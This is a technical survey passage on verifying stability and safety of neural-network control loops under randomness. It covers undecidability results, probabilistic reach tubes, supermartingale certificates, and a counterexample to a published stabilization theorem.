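No improvement in these methods will produce one that settles every case. Korda proved that no algorithm can decide, for every linear discrete-time plant with a ReLU controller,

x⁺ = Ax + BN(x),

whether it is globally asymptotically stable. The proof builds on a theorem that Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis published in 2001. They showed that the question is undecidable for saturated linear systems, x⁺ = sat(Dx), where D is a matrix of rational numbers and sat cuts every entry off at −1 and 1. Two ReLUs can reproduce the cut-off exactly:

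sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

If A = 0, B is the identity, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer computes sat(Dx), then the linear plant with this network as its controller behaves exactly like the saturated system. An algorithm for Korda's question would therefore also solve the problem that Blondel and colleagues proved undecidable.

No formula based on the plant and the weights can therefore give the polynomial degree at which an engineer should give up on finding a sum-of-squares certificate. If there were such a formula, solving the program at that degree would decide stability. Like the undecidability theorem in the previous section, this theorem does not make any particular loop unverifiable. Every stable loop in Korda's tests received a certificate, and he remarks that worst-case analysis may be the wrong guide for this reason.

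An algorithm can still check a given certificate V if V, the plant and the controller consist of polynomials and ReLUs with rational coefficients. The Lyapunov conditions on a box are then a finite statement about polynomial inequalities. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide all such statements, though it is far too slow for large networks.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking their class of certificates is nevertheless hard. Given a ReLU network V, deciding whether V is positive away from zero and deciding whether a positive V decreases are both co-NP-complete. For a problem in co-NP, every "no" has a short proof, which here is a state that violates the condition. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. The first problem is hard because the regions are hard to find. Given a list of all their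 corners, one could solve it by evaluating V once at each corner. The second remains hard even within a single region, because it involves maximising a quadratic function over a polyhedron, which is itself hard.

For general nonlinear plants, Hyperlyve's check that V decreases has no guaranteed stopping time. If the largest value of V̇ in some region is only just below zero, the program may have to split that region very many times before its bounds are tight enough.

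## What does randomness do to reachable sets and to stability?

Engineers usually model gusts of wind, sensor noise and uneven friction as random. In discrete time the loop becomes x⁺ = g(x, w), where g combines the plant with the controller and w is a random disturbance, independent from step to step. One initial state then leads to many possible trajectories. The guarantees that can be proved about them depend mainly on whether the disturbance is bounded and whether its effect vanishes at the equilibrium.

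### Bounded noise

With k = 1.5 and a control period of ln 2 seconds, the running example follows x⁺ = 0.5x. Suppose a disturbance acts once per period:

x⁺ = 0.5x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1.

If |x| ≤ r, then |x⁺| ≤ 0.5r + 0.1. Starting from [−1, 1], the radius of the reachable set is 0.6 after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three. The interval [−0.3, 0.3] maps into [−0.25, 0.25], so [−0.3, 0.3] is invariant whatever the disturbance. The distance to the smaller interval [−0.2, 0.2] at least halves at every step, so every trajectory converges to that interval.

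When the noise is bounded, the reachability tools and the inclusion test work as before, without probabilities. The claim that such tools do not apply to stochastic stability is therefore too broad.

However, the worst case can be very pessimistic. In the slower loop x⁺ = 0.99x + w, the same calculation gives the interval [−10, 10]. But if w is uniformly distributed and the state starts at 0, the state's standard deviation never exceeds 0.41, and at any given step the state is within ±2 with a probability above 99.99%. Even if every disturbance took its largest value, the state would need 230 steps to reach 9. In *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024) criticise worst-case analysis for treating an extremely rare sequence of disturbances as representative.

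Over infinite time, however, the worst case is accurate. A run of a thousand disturbances all close to 0.1 is extremely unlikely to begin at any particular step, but with probability one such runs occur infinitely often. The trajectory therefore comes arbitrarily close to 10 infinitely often. An interval much smaller than [−10, 10] can contain the state nearly all the time, but the state will eventually leave it.

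### Unbounded noise

Now let w in x⁺ = 0.5x + w be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. A Gaussian variable can take any real value, so the worst-case reachable set after one step is the whole real line. Liu and colleagues give a simpler example, x⁺ = x + w.

The same happens in continuous time, where the usual model of noise is the Wiener process W, a random path whose change over s seconds is Gaussian with mean zero and variance s, and independent of all earlier changes. Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, point out that the system dX = dW can be anywhere in the state space after any positive time.

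No bounded set is invariant under such noise. Take the interval [−R, R]. Wherever the state is now, the probability that the next state lies outside the interval is at least

q = P(|w| > R),

which is positive for every R. The probability of staying inside for K steps is therefore at most (1 − q)ᴷ, which tends to zero. The trajectory leaves the interval with probability one, and the argument starts afresh each time it returns, so it leaves infinitely often. Convergence to a bounded set is impossible, even though the loop without noise converges to zero.

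The loop is still well behaved in other respects. The probability distribution of the state converges to a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.115. In the long run, the state spends about 1% of its time outside [−0.3, 0.3]. It leaves [−1, 1] about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ steps, or once in about five billion years at one step every 0.69 seconds. An engineer could reasonably call this loop stable, but a proof of its stability has to be about probabilities or distributions.

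### Noise that vanishes at the equilibrium

Some disturbances disappear when the system is at rest. If an actuator's output fluctuates in proportion to the command, for example, there is no noise when the command is zero. Take the running example with a gain of 0.5, which is too weak to stabilise the plant, and let the actuator's random fluctuation be three times the command. The sign of the noise makes no difference, so the loop is

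dX = 0.5X dt + 1.5X dW.

To solve it, consider the logarithm of X. Over a short time dt, X changes by the fraction z = 0.5 dt + 1.5 dW, and ln(1 + z) is approximately z − z²/2. Since dW has variance dt, the average of z² is 2.25 dt. In the limit, the logarithm follows

d(ln X) = (0.5 − 1.125) dt + 1.5 dW = −0.625 dt + 1.5 dW,

and so

X(t) = x₀ exp(−0.625t + 1.5W(t)).

The Wiener process typically grows only like √t, so the term −0.625t eventually dominates and X converges to zero with probability one. But the mean of X(t) is x₀e^(0.5t), which grows without limit. After 10 seconds the median is 0.002x₀ and the mean is 148x₀. The mean is so high because of a few very large paths, with fewer than 1% of all paths above it.

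Noise can stabilise a loop in this way because equal percentage gains and losses compound to a net loss. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original amount. For dX = aX dt + bX dW, the growth rate of a typical path is a − b²/2.

In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) use the case a = b = 1 to show that a certificate for the noise-free system cannot simply be reused for the noisy one. The growth rate is ½ with the noise and 1 without it. In the loop above, removing the noise reverses the conclusion, since ẋ = 0.5x diverges.

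A worst-case analysis of this loop doesn't help either, because from any positive start the path can be at any positive value a moment later. Bounding the noise would not necessarily fix this. Suppose a coin toss at each step decides whether the state is multiplied by 2 or by 0.3. One step of each kind multiplies the state by 0.6, so trajectories converge to zero with probability one, but after 100 steps the worst-case reachable set extends to 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ times the initial state. That value is reachable, but the trajectory that doubles forever has probability zero. Neustroev and colleagues object to worst-case reasoning because it has to allow for such trajectories.

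### Definitions of stochastic stability

Lechner and colleagues use the strongest of the common definitions. A set Λ is almost-surely asymptotically stable if no disturbance can carry a trajectory out of it and

P(d(x(t), Λ) → 0 as t → ∞) = 1 for every initial state.

No bounded set satisfies the first condition in the loop with Gaussian noise. Lechner and colleagues assume a closed and bounded state space, which also rules out adding unbounded noise to the state.

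Stability in probability is the random counterpart of Lyapunov stability. An equilibrium at 0 has this property if

for every ε > 0 and every p > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x₀‖ < δ implies P(‖X(t)‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − p.

The loop with the fluctuating actuator satisfies this, and the margin can be calculated exactly. The probability that X ever reaches M times its initial value is M^(−5/9), by a standard formula for a Wiener process with downward drift. For M = 10 this is 28%. To stay below a tolerance forever with 99% probability, X has to start about 4,000 times closer to zero than the tolerance. So a system can converge with probability one and still be quite likely to make a large excursion first.

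Probabilistic safety over a finite horizon, as Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, define it, requires that

P(X(t) ∈ C for all t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − p

for every initial state in a given set, where C is the safe set. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses a similar quantity over N steps and designs controllers to maximise it. This kind of safety does not depend on convergence in either direction, as the examples show.

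| Loop | Convergence with probability one | Stability in probability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁺ = 0.5x + w, w within ±0.1 | to [−0.2, 0.2] | yes, for that interval, and even with certainty | stays within ±0.3 for ever if it starts there |
| Same, w Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 | not to any bounded set | no | from 0, leaves ±1 within 1,000 steps with probability below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| dX = 0.5X dt + 1.5X dW | to 0 | yes, for 0 | stays below 10x₀ for ever with probability 72% |

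Authors also combine and weaken these properties. Neustroev and colleagues specify one probability for reaching a target without entering an unsafe set and another for staying in the target forever afterwards, and both may be below one. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) defines the largest probabilistic region of attraction as the states from which the system converges to the equilibrium with positive probability. A state from which only one trajectory in a hundred converges would belong to this region, so membership guarantees much less than it does for a deterministic loop.

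### Probabilistic reach tubes

Since the worst-case reachable set is useless for unbounded noise, Jafarpour, Liu and Chen compute a set that contains the state with high probability. A probabilistic reachable set at time t, which we can write Rₚ(t), satisfies

P(X(t) ∈ Rₚ(t)) ≥ 1 − p

for every initial state in X₀. Their method separates the noise from everything else. Each random trajectory X has a noise-free partner x with the same initial state and the same inputs. If X(t) is within a distance r of x(t) with probability at least 1 − p, then the noise-free reachable set, enlarged by r in every direction, is a valid choice for Rₚ(t). Any of the tools in the second section can supply the noise-free set, so only r is new.

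To bound r, the method needs the strength σ of the noise and a number c that limits how fast two noise-free trajectories can separate. Their distance may grow at most like e^(ct), and it shrinks if c is negative. Then

r² = S(t) · (a₁n + a₂ ln(1/p)), with S(t) = σ²(e^(2ct) − 1)/(2c),

where n is the number of state variables and a₁ and a₂ are constants. For n = 1 they can be 2 ln 2 and 2. The older approach bounded the average of the squared distance and used Markov's inequality, which gives r² = nS(t)/p. The difference is large when p is small. For p = 10⁻¹⁰, the factor √(1/p) is 100,000 while √(ln(1/p)) is only 4.8.

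In the running example with k = 1.5 and noise of strength 0.1, the system is dX = −0.5X dt + 0.1 dW, so c = −0.5. For p = 0.001 and t = 2 seconds, the new formula gives r ≈ 0.36, while the older one gives 2.9. The noise-free reachable set from [−0.1, 0.1] has radius 0.037 at that time. Adding the new formula's r to this radius shows that X is within ±0.40 with probability at least 99.9%.

This statement applies only to a single moment. In their last example, Jafarpour, Liu and Chen apply such sets to a small vehicle driving past obstacles and conclude that it is safe at all times up to 5 seconds with 99.9% probability. Their theorem does not support this conclusion, because different trajectories can fail at different moments and the probabilities of failure add up. In their 2025 paper, they acknowledge that the earlier bounds certify safety only at one time.

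The later paper therefore defines a probabilistic tube, a radius r(t) for which

P(‖X(t) − x(t)‖ ≤ r(t) for all t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − p.

In discrete time one can get such a tube by dividing the permitted failure probability p equally among the T steps, which replaces ln(1/p) by ln(T/p). That does not work in continuous time, since there are infinitely many moments between 0 and T. For loops with negative c, Liu and colleagues instead cut the horizon into short intervals of length h. They apply the single-time bound at the ends of the intervals and bound the largest deviation within each one by a martingale argument (the next section explains the idea). The result is

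r(t) = σ (√(1 − e^(2ct)) + √(e^(−2ch) − 1)) / √(−2c) · √(a₁n + a₂ ln(2T/(ph))).

For the running example with h = 0.01 seconds and p = 0.001, the tube has a radius of at most 0.62 over a horizon of 20 seconds. Extending the horizon to a year increases this bound only to 0.85. But the radius must keep growing with T, because these trajectories eventually leave every bounded interval.

Liu and colleagues used the new tube to verify that a vehicle of the same kind avoids three round obstacles with 99.9% probability over horizons of 2 and 5 seconds. They also tested a controller for three masses connected by springs. With the older bound, the planning problem had no solution when the allowed failure probability was below 4%, but the new bound made it solvable at 0.2%, and all 3,000 simulated trajectories met the safety constraints.

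In *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) extend the method to loops whose rate c and measure of distance change over time. Their example is a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically and must reach a goal region in 2.5 seconds without hitting obstacles. For 99.99% probability, the tube's radius in position is at most 0.54, while the standard older bound gives more than 10. However, they estimated c by sampling, so the 99.99% depends on that estimate. Their 10,000 collision-free simulations are weak evidence for such a small failure probability, because if it were exactly 0.01%, 10,000 simulations would all avoid collisions 37% of the time.

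The controllers in these examples are not neural networks. The theorems allow neural networks, but they require a bound on c for the whole closed loop, and in the 2024 and 2025 papers a single bound must hold at every state. Even with a simple controller, this requirement can make the tube grow exponentially. If the actuator in the running example saturates at ±1, two trajectories beyond the saturation point separate at the plant's own rate, so the bound must be c = 1 even though trajectories near zero approach one another.

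### A fixed probability of error at every step

Many methods still give a separate guarantee for each point in time. *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (November 2026) constructs sets that contain the state with probability 1 − p at each step up to a finite horizon.

Suppose p is 0.001 and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. Adding up the failure probabilities gives a bound of 1 after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, and from then on the bound gives no information about the trajectory as a whole. The true probability of at least one failure depends on how failures at different steps are related, which the per-step figure of 99.9% doesn't specify. If the only random event is a sensor fault that is present from the start in one system out of a thousand, the probability stays at 0.1% however long the system runs.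 If failures at different steps are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is 37%, and after an hour it is practically zero.

To prove something about all future time, we need the failure probabilities to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If pₖ is the probability that the trajectory is outside a set at step k, then the sum of all pₖ bounds the probability that it is ever outside. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a finite sum also means that, with probability one, the trajectory is outside at only finitely many steps.

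In the loop with the fluctuating actuator, the probability that X is above its initial value is 9% after 10 seconds and 0.0015% after 100, and it continues to fall exponentially. The probability of exceeding any smaller positive threshold also eventually falls exponentially, which is consistent with X converging to zero. With Gaussian noise that does not vanish, the probability of being outside [−0.3, 0.3] settles at about 1% at each step, so the sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite.

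### GoTube's confidence level

*GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) also attaches a percentage to a reach tube, but here the randomness comes only from the algorithm. The systems are deterministic differential equations that start from a ball of initial states. The algorithm samples states from this ball and uses them to estimate how large the tube has to be.

At each time tⱼ, GoTube does the following:

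1. It picks random points on the surface of the initial ball and simulates the trajectories from them and from the centre. The surface is enough, because the flow of the differential equation carries the surface of the ball to the surface of the reachable set.
2. It records m, the largest distance between a sampled trajectory and the central one.
3. Around each sample it draws a cap, a patch of the surface on which the distance is likely to stay below μm. The factor μ is slightly above 1, typically 1.1. The size of the cap depends on the stretching factor at the sample, as in LRT-NG, and on a statistical estimate of how much that factor varies between points.
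4. If the caps cover enough of the surface for the chosen confidence level 1 − γ, it returns a ball of radius μm. Otherwise it takes more samples.

GoTube guarantees that P(μm ≥ m*) ≥ 1 − γ, where m* is the true largest distance and the probability is over the choice of samples. If 100 people each ran GoTube on the same loop with a confidence level of 99%, we would expect at most about one to get a ball that is too small at time tⱼ. The 99% is not the share of trajectories that stay inside the tube, or the chance that the system behaves safely on a future run. Once a ball has been computed, it either contains all the trajectories at that time or it does not, no matter how many times the system runs.

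The theorem also treats each time separately, although Gruenbacher and colleagues describe the confidence level as applying to the whole tube. If a tube is made of 100 balls, each at 99% confidence, the 1% chances of failure could add up to 100%, leaving no guarantee for the tube as a whole. Using the same samples at successive times may make the tube's true confidence much higher.

In return, GoTube avoids the accumulation of error that stops other tools. On the cart-pole with two continuous-time neural controllers, it computed tubes for 10 seconds at 95% confidence, while LRT-NG's tubes blew up over the same horizon. For a model of a car, GoTube's tube was still tight after 40 seconds at 99% confidence, using 20,000 samples and an hour of computation, while the other tools' tubes had blown up by about 20 seconds. The number of samples it needs rises steeply with the number of state variables.

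Gruenbacher and colleagues state that GoTube is not yet suitable for stochastic systems. Later descriptions can obscure this limitation. For example, *TubeDAgger* (2025) uses GoTube to bound the states that a learned controller visits, but calls the result a "stochastic reach-tube" and describes the method as propagating probability distributions through the dynamics.

*GenCtrl* (2026) points out that a sampling method for a random system has to account for randomness in both the system and the sampling. The method's guarantee therefore needs two numbers. For example, if 3,000 independent simulations of a random loop all stay inside a fixed tube, we can say with 95% confidence that the loop stays inside it with a probability of at least 99.9%. The 99.9% accounts for randomness in the loop itself, while the 95% accounts for the chance that the 3,000 simulations were unrepresentative.

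## How is convergence with probability one proved?

In a random loop, a Lyapunov function that falls at every step is often too much to ask for, because one unlucky disturbance can push the state away from the target. The usual replacement is a function that falls on average, which can succeed where worst-case reachability fails. For example, let

x⁺ = wx,

where w is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, independently at every step, and let the target be [−0.1, 0.1]. From x = 1 the worst-case reachable set contains 1 after any number of steps, because w might be 1 every time. The reachable set therefore never fits inside the target, however long the horizon. But one step multiplies |x| by 0.75 on average, and this is enough to prove that the state reaches the target with probability one.

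### A function that falls on average

Lechner and colleagues call V a ranking supermartingale for a target set Λ if V is continuous, never negative, and there is a fixed ε > 0 such that

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside Λ,

where E is the average over the disturbance. A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its present value. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced the ranking version in 2013 to prove that computer programs with random choices terminate.

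The theorem assumes that the state space is closed and bounded, that the plant and the controller are Lipschitz continuous, and that Λ is invariant under every disturbance. Under these assumptions, if V is a ranking supermartingale for Λ, every trajectory converges to Λ with probability one. V is used only to prove that trajectories reach Λ, and they stay there because Λ is assumed to be invariant, which must be proved separately.

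In the halving example, V = |x| falls by 0.25|x| on average, which is more than 0.025 everywhere outside the target, so ε = 0.025 works. The target is invariant because neither value of w can increase |x|.

Older stochastic versions of Lyapunov functions must equal zero throughout the target. A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero over a whole region, so Lechner and colleagues drop that condition. In exchange, they require V to fall by a fixed amount outside the target, while the older versions allow any decrease.

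### The proof and the time it takes

Let T be the first step at which the trajectory is in Λ, and freeze the value of V from then on. At each step j, the average of V falls by at least ε times the probability that the trajectory is still outside. After i steps the average is therefore at most

V(x₀) − ε · (P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > i − 1)).

V is never negative, so the sum in brackets cannot exceed V(x₀)/ε, however large i is. Summed over all steps, these probabilities equal the mean of T, so

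E[T] ≤ V(x₀)/ε.

Because the mean time to reach Λ is finite, the trajectory reaches Λ with probability one. In the halving example, the mean time from x = 1 is at most 1/0.025 = 40 steps.

Markov's inequality then bounds the chance of a long wait:

P(T ≥ t) ≤ V(x₀)/(εt).

If V never changes by more than c in one step, Azuma's inequality, a standard result about supermartingales with bounded jumps, gives a bound that falls exponentially:

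P(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(εV(x₀)/(c + ε)²) · exp(−ε²t/(2(c + ε)²)).

Lechner and colleagues state this bound with c as the largest jump in the state, but their proof works only if c is the largest jump in V. The two can differ greatly, because multiplying V by 1,000 makes every jump in V 1,000 times as large without changing the loop or the jumps in its state. If V has Lipschitz constant L, its jumps are at most L times those of the state.

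The bounds depend heavily on the choice of V. The state needs four halvings to get from 1 to below 0.1, and each takes two steps on average, so the true mean is 8 steps. The function V = log₂(20|x|), set to zero where |x| < 0.05, falls by exactly 0.5 on average outside the target and gives a bound close to this mean.

| Quantity, starting from x = 1 | Bound from V = \|x\| | Bound from V = log₂(20\|x\|) | True value |
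|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of steps to the target | 40 | 8.6 | 8 |
| P(T ≥ 80), by Markov's inequality | 50% | 11% | about 10⁻¹⁹ |
| P(T ≥ 80), by Azuma's inequality | 100% | 3% | about 10⁻¹⁹ |

### Learning V and checking it on a grid

Lechner and colleagues train V as a neural network in a learner-verifier loop like those for deterministic systems. The new difficulties are that the condition involves an average over disturbances and that the verifier has to prove it holds at infinitely many states.

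They solve the second problem with a grid. Choose finitely many states so that every state outside the target is within a distance τ, called the mesh, of one of them. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants of V, the plant and the controller. Moving from a grid state to a neighbour at most τ away changes V by at most L_V τ, and changes the expected next value of V by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The verifier therefore checks a stricter condition at each grid state x̃,

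E[V(x̃⁺)] < V(x̃) − τK, with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

If it holds at all grid states, V falls on average everywhere outside the target, by at least some fixed amount.

In the halving example, with states between −1 and 1 and V = |x|, K is 2. A grid with points 0.025 apart has τ = 0.0125, so V has to fall by more than 0.025 at each point. At the points nearest the target, ±0.1125, V falls by 0.028, and the check succeeds. The grid covers both sides of the target with 72 points.

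As with ReachNN's grids, the number of points grows exponentially with dimension. With 80 points per axis, six state variables need 262 billion points. Large Lipschitz constants also require a finer grid, so the learner penalises them during training.

The expected value E[V(x̃⁺)] has no simple formula when V is a neural network. Sampling would give only a statistical estimate, so the verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells. On each cell, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on V at the next state. The average of these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities, is at least as large as the true expected value. For the system x⁺ = 0.5x + w from the previous section, with w uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 and V = |x|, the true expected value one step after x = 0.4 is 0.2. The bound is 0.25 with two cells and 0.205 with 20. For unbounded noise, the method first transforms each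 noise variable into one uniform between 0 and 1.

The proof does not depend on how the learner finds V, so the learner can use sampling. For each grid state, it simulates a set of possible next states, and the penalty is the amount by which the average of V over those states violates the stricter condition. When the verifier finds a state that fails, the learner simulates more next states from it and trains again.

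Lechner and colleagues tested the method on two systems with two state variables each, an inverted pendulum and a linear plant whose input is limited to ±1. Both systems have bounded, triangular noise, and their controllers have two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs. The sum of the state variables' absolute values started at 0.5 or less and had to fall to 0.2 or less.

| System | Rounds of training and checking | Mesh τ | Total time |
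|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant with limited input | 4 | 0.002 | 559 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.01 | 176 s |

The method found a valid V for both. However, the algorithm assumes without checking that the target is invariant. Because the noise is bounded, a reachability computation could prove this by showing that every state reachable from the target in one step is still in the target.

### Training the controller together with V

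If a controller does not stabilise the loop, no V can pass the check, so it makes sense to let the learner change the controller too. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) tested this on the linear plant in *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems*. They first trained the controller with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for each step in the target. They then trained V, either keeping the controller fixed or training it together with V. The table shows how many of 10 runs ended with a proof.

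| Rounds of reinforcement learning beforehand | Controller fixed | Controller adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 6 | 7 |
| 40 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |

Three of the 40 runs succeeded only with joint training. Neither version succeeded without reinforcement learning beforehand. In one failed run, the condition held everywhere except at a single state near the edge, but repairing that state would have required changing both networks over the whole state space, which training by small steps rarely achieves. Joint training can therefore repair a controller that almost works, but it is a poor way to find one from scratch.

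### The expected rate of change in continuous time

In continuous time, the expected change per step becomes an expected rate of change. For a system with one state variable, dX = a(X) dt + b(X) dW, this rate is

GV(x) = a(x)V′(x) + ½b(x)²V″(x).

The operator G is called the infinitesimal generator. Its first term is the V̇ of a deterministic loop. The second term appears because random movements up and down cancel on average in X, but not in V if V is curved. Where V curves downwards, the noise lowers the average of V.

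The loop with the fluctuating actuator, dX = 0.5X dt + 1.5X dW, converges to zero with probability one even though its mean grows. V = x² cannot prove this, since GV = 3.25x² is positive. A flatter function can. For V = |x|ᵖ and x ≠ 0,

GV = (0.5p + 1.125p(p − 1))|x|ᵖ = p(1.125p − 0.625)|x|ᵖ,

which is negative for every p between 0 and 5/9. With p = 0.2 the result is GV = −0.08V. The function has a sharp point at zero, where the formula fails, but a trajectory that starts elsewhere never reaches zero exactly.

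The discrete-time argument about the mean carries over. GV is at most −0.08 · 0.1^0.2 ≈ −0.05 between |x| = 0.1 and |x| = 1, and even lower above 1. A trajectory that starts at 1 therefore reaches [−0.1, 0.1] with probability one, and the mean time it takes is at most about 20 seconds (the true mean is 3.7 seconds).

### Reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states

To include safety, the proof needs a bound on how high V can climb on the way. If Z is a supermartingale that is never negative, then

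P(Z ever reaches λ) ≤ Z₀/λ.

For example, a gambler who starts with 1 dollar, never goes into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 10% chance of ever holding 10 dollars. If the chance were higher, quitting at 10 dollars would leave the gambler with more than 1 dollar on average. This maximal inequality applies to all moments at once. The probabilistic tubes of the previous section use the same kind of argument to bound the largest deviation within each short interval.

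For the fluctuating actuator, p = 5/9 gives GV = 0. The inequality then bounds the probability of ever reaching M times the initial value by M^(−5/9), which matches the exact formula in the previous section.

Neustroev and colleagues combine these ideas into a certificate for reaching a target, avoiding unsafe states on the way, and then staying in the target. It uses four levels of V, α_S < β_S < α_RA < β_RA. If V does not depend on time, the conditions are:

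1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most α_RA on the initial set.
3. V is at least β_RA on the unsafe set.
4. Outside the target, wherever V ≤ β_RA, GV is below some fixed negative number.
5. The set where V ≤ β_S lies inside the target.
6. Inside the target, GV is also below some fixed negative number wherever V is between α_S and β_RA.

By the theorem, a trajectory has probability at least 1 − α_RA/β_RA of reaching the target without entering the unsafe set, and then probability at least 1 − α_S/β_S of staying in the target.

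The choice of V again affects the first bound. Suppose the fluctuating-actuator loop starts at 1 and has to reach [−0.1, 0.1] before |x| reaches 10. The certified probability is 1 − 10^(−0.2) ≈ 37% with V = |x|^0.2 and 68% with V = |x|^0.5. An exponent just below 5/9 gives almost 72%, but V then falls very slowly, so the bound on the time is weaker.

Neustroev and colleagues train V as a network with smooth activations, because G involves second derivatives. A verifier divides the domain into boxes, bounds V and GV on each by interval arithmetic, and splits boxes whose bounds are too loose. They tested the method on two systems, each with two state variables: a pendulum with a neural controller, and a system whose noise is proportional to its state. The specification required 90% for each of the two probabilities. Over five runs, training the certificate took an average of 3.2 verification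 attempts of 15 seconds each for the pendulum and 11.2 attempts of 21 seconds each for the other system.

As with a Lyapunov function checked on a box, the proof fails if trajectories can leave the checked domain. The unsafe set covers only two corners of the domain in the pendulum test and only a strip along one side in the other test, so the conditions do not require V to be high along the rest of the boundary.

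### Training until the conditions hold

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, close this loophole by defining the unsafe set to surround all the safe states. A trajectory then has to enter the unsafe set before it can leave the domain. Their certificate covers reaching and avoiding but not staying.

Their main change is to divide the domain into boxes and compute the training penalty from the bounds on each box, instead of training on sampled states and verifying afterwards. When the penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold on every box and the proof is complete. The program splits the boxes with the worst violations and merges neighbouring boxes that satisfy the conditions comfortably.

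For a comparison, Kong and colleagues removed the conditions about staying from Neustroev and colleagues' program. Both programs had to certify a probability of 95%. Every system except the pendulum has noise proportional to the state.

| System | State variables | Neustroev and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 129 s, 49,306 boxes | 423 s, 9,227 boxes |
| Proportional noise | 2 | 54 s, 92,911 boxes | 14 s, 607 boxes |
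| Proportional noise | 3 | out of memory | 640 s, 7,319 boxes |
| Proportional noise | 4 | not attempted | 4,241 s, 61,228 boxes |
| Proportional noise | 5 | not attempted | 114,282 s, 342,208 boxes |

The new method uses far fewer boxes, but computing time still rises steeply with the number of variables, and a five-variable system took almost 32 hours. The method can also train the controller together with V. Kong and colleagues used this to obtain certified controllers for four systems, including a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which has to move from near-hover to forward flight. That took 23 hours.

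For larger systems, they offer a statistical alternative that needs no boxes. It checks the conditions at randomly chosen states and adjusts only the last layer of V, which turns the search into a linear program. With a million samples, it took 94 seconds on a system with 10 state variables. It guarantees, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, that a state drawn from the sampling distribution has at most a 0.013% chance of violating the conditions.

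This does not prove that the loop reaches its target with the computed probability. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion follows only if the conditions also hold in the remaining region. In high dimensions, a region with little volume can still be wide. If the samples are spread evenly, the remaining region could have 0.013% of the domain's volume, and in ten dimensions a cube of that volume is 41% as wide as the domain along every axis. Trajectories could easily pass through it or get stuck there.

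### Why reaching does not imply staying

If the target is not invariant, a ranking supermartingale proves that trajectories reach it but not that they stay there. An example is the previous section's loop x⁺ = 0.5x + w, where w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. For V = |x|, the average after one step is at most 0.5|x| + 0.08. Outside [−0.3, 0.3], V therefore falls by at least 0.07 per step on average, so every trajectory reaches this interval with probability one. It also leaves the interval infinitely often, although the ranking supermartingale guarantees that it returns each time.

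Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, set out to remove the assumption of invariance. They object that, for a pendulum, it presupposes a controller that already keeps the pendulum upright despite disturbances. Their stabilizing ranking supermartingale has to fall by ε on average in part of the target too. Let Δ be the largest distance that the state can move in one step. For some M > 0 and δ > 0, the conditions are:

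- V is never negative.
- E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε wherever V(x) ≥ M.
- V(x) ≥ M + L_V Δ + δ everywhere outside the target.

The set S where V ≤ M lies inside the target, and trajectories reach it with probability one by the earlier argument. One step from S can raise V to at most M + L_V Δ. To leave the target, the trajectory then has to raise V by a further δ while V is falling on average. The maximal inequality bounds the probability of this by

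p = (M + L_V Δ)/(M + L_V Δ + δ) < 1.

Ansaripour and colleagues conclude that a trajectory leaves the target and returns more than N times with probability at most pᴺ. This bound tends to zero as N grows, so they infer that every trajectory eventually stays in the target for ever.

But the bound p covers only the time until the trajectory returns to S. Inside S, V may rise on average, so after each return the trajectory gets a new chance to leave. A simple random walk shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let

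x⁺ = |x + w|, with w = −1 with probability 0.6 and w = +1 with probability 0.4,

and let the state start at 0 and the target be [0, 10]. Take V = x and M = 1. For x ≥ 1, V falls by 0.2 on average. The largest step is 1 and L_V is 1, so the last condition requires V ≥ 2 + δ outside the target, which holds with δ = 8. All the conditions are therefore satisfied, with p = 2/10.

Yet the walk can get from any whole number to any other, and it keeps coming back to 0. After each return, it has the same positive chance of climbing to 11 before the next one, so with probability one it reaches 11 infinitely often. In the long run it leaves [0, 10] about once every 350 steps and spends 1.4% of its time outside. The chance of leaving during a single excursion from S is below 20%, but there are infinitely many excursions. Capping the walk at 20 to make the state space bounded does not change this. Ansaripour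 and colleagues also claim a bound on the total number of steps outside the target, which fails for the same reason.

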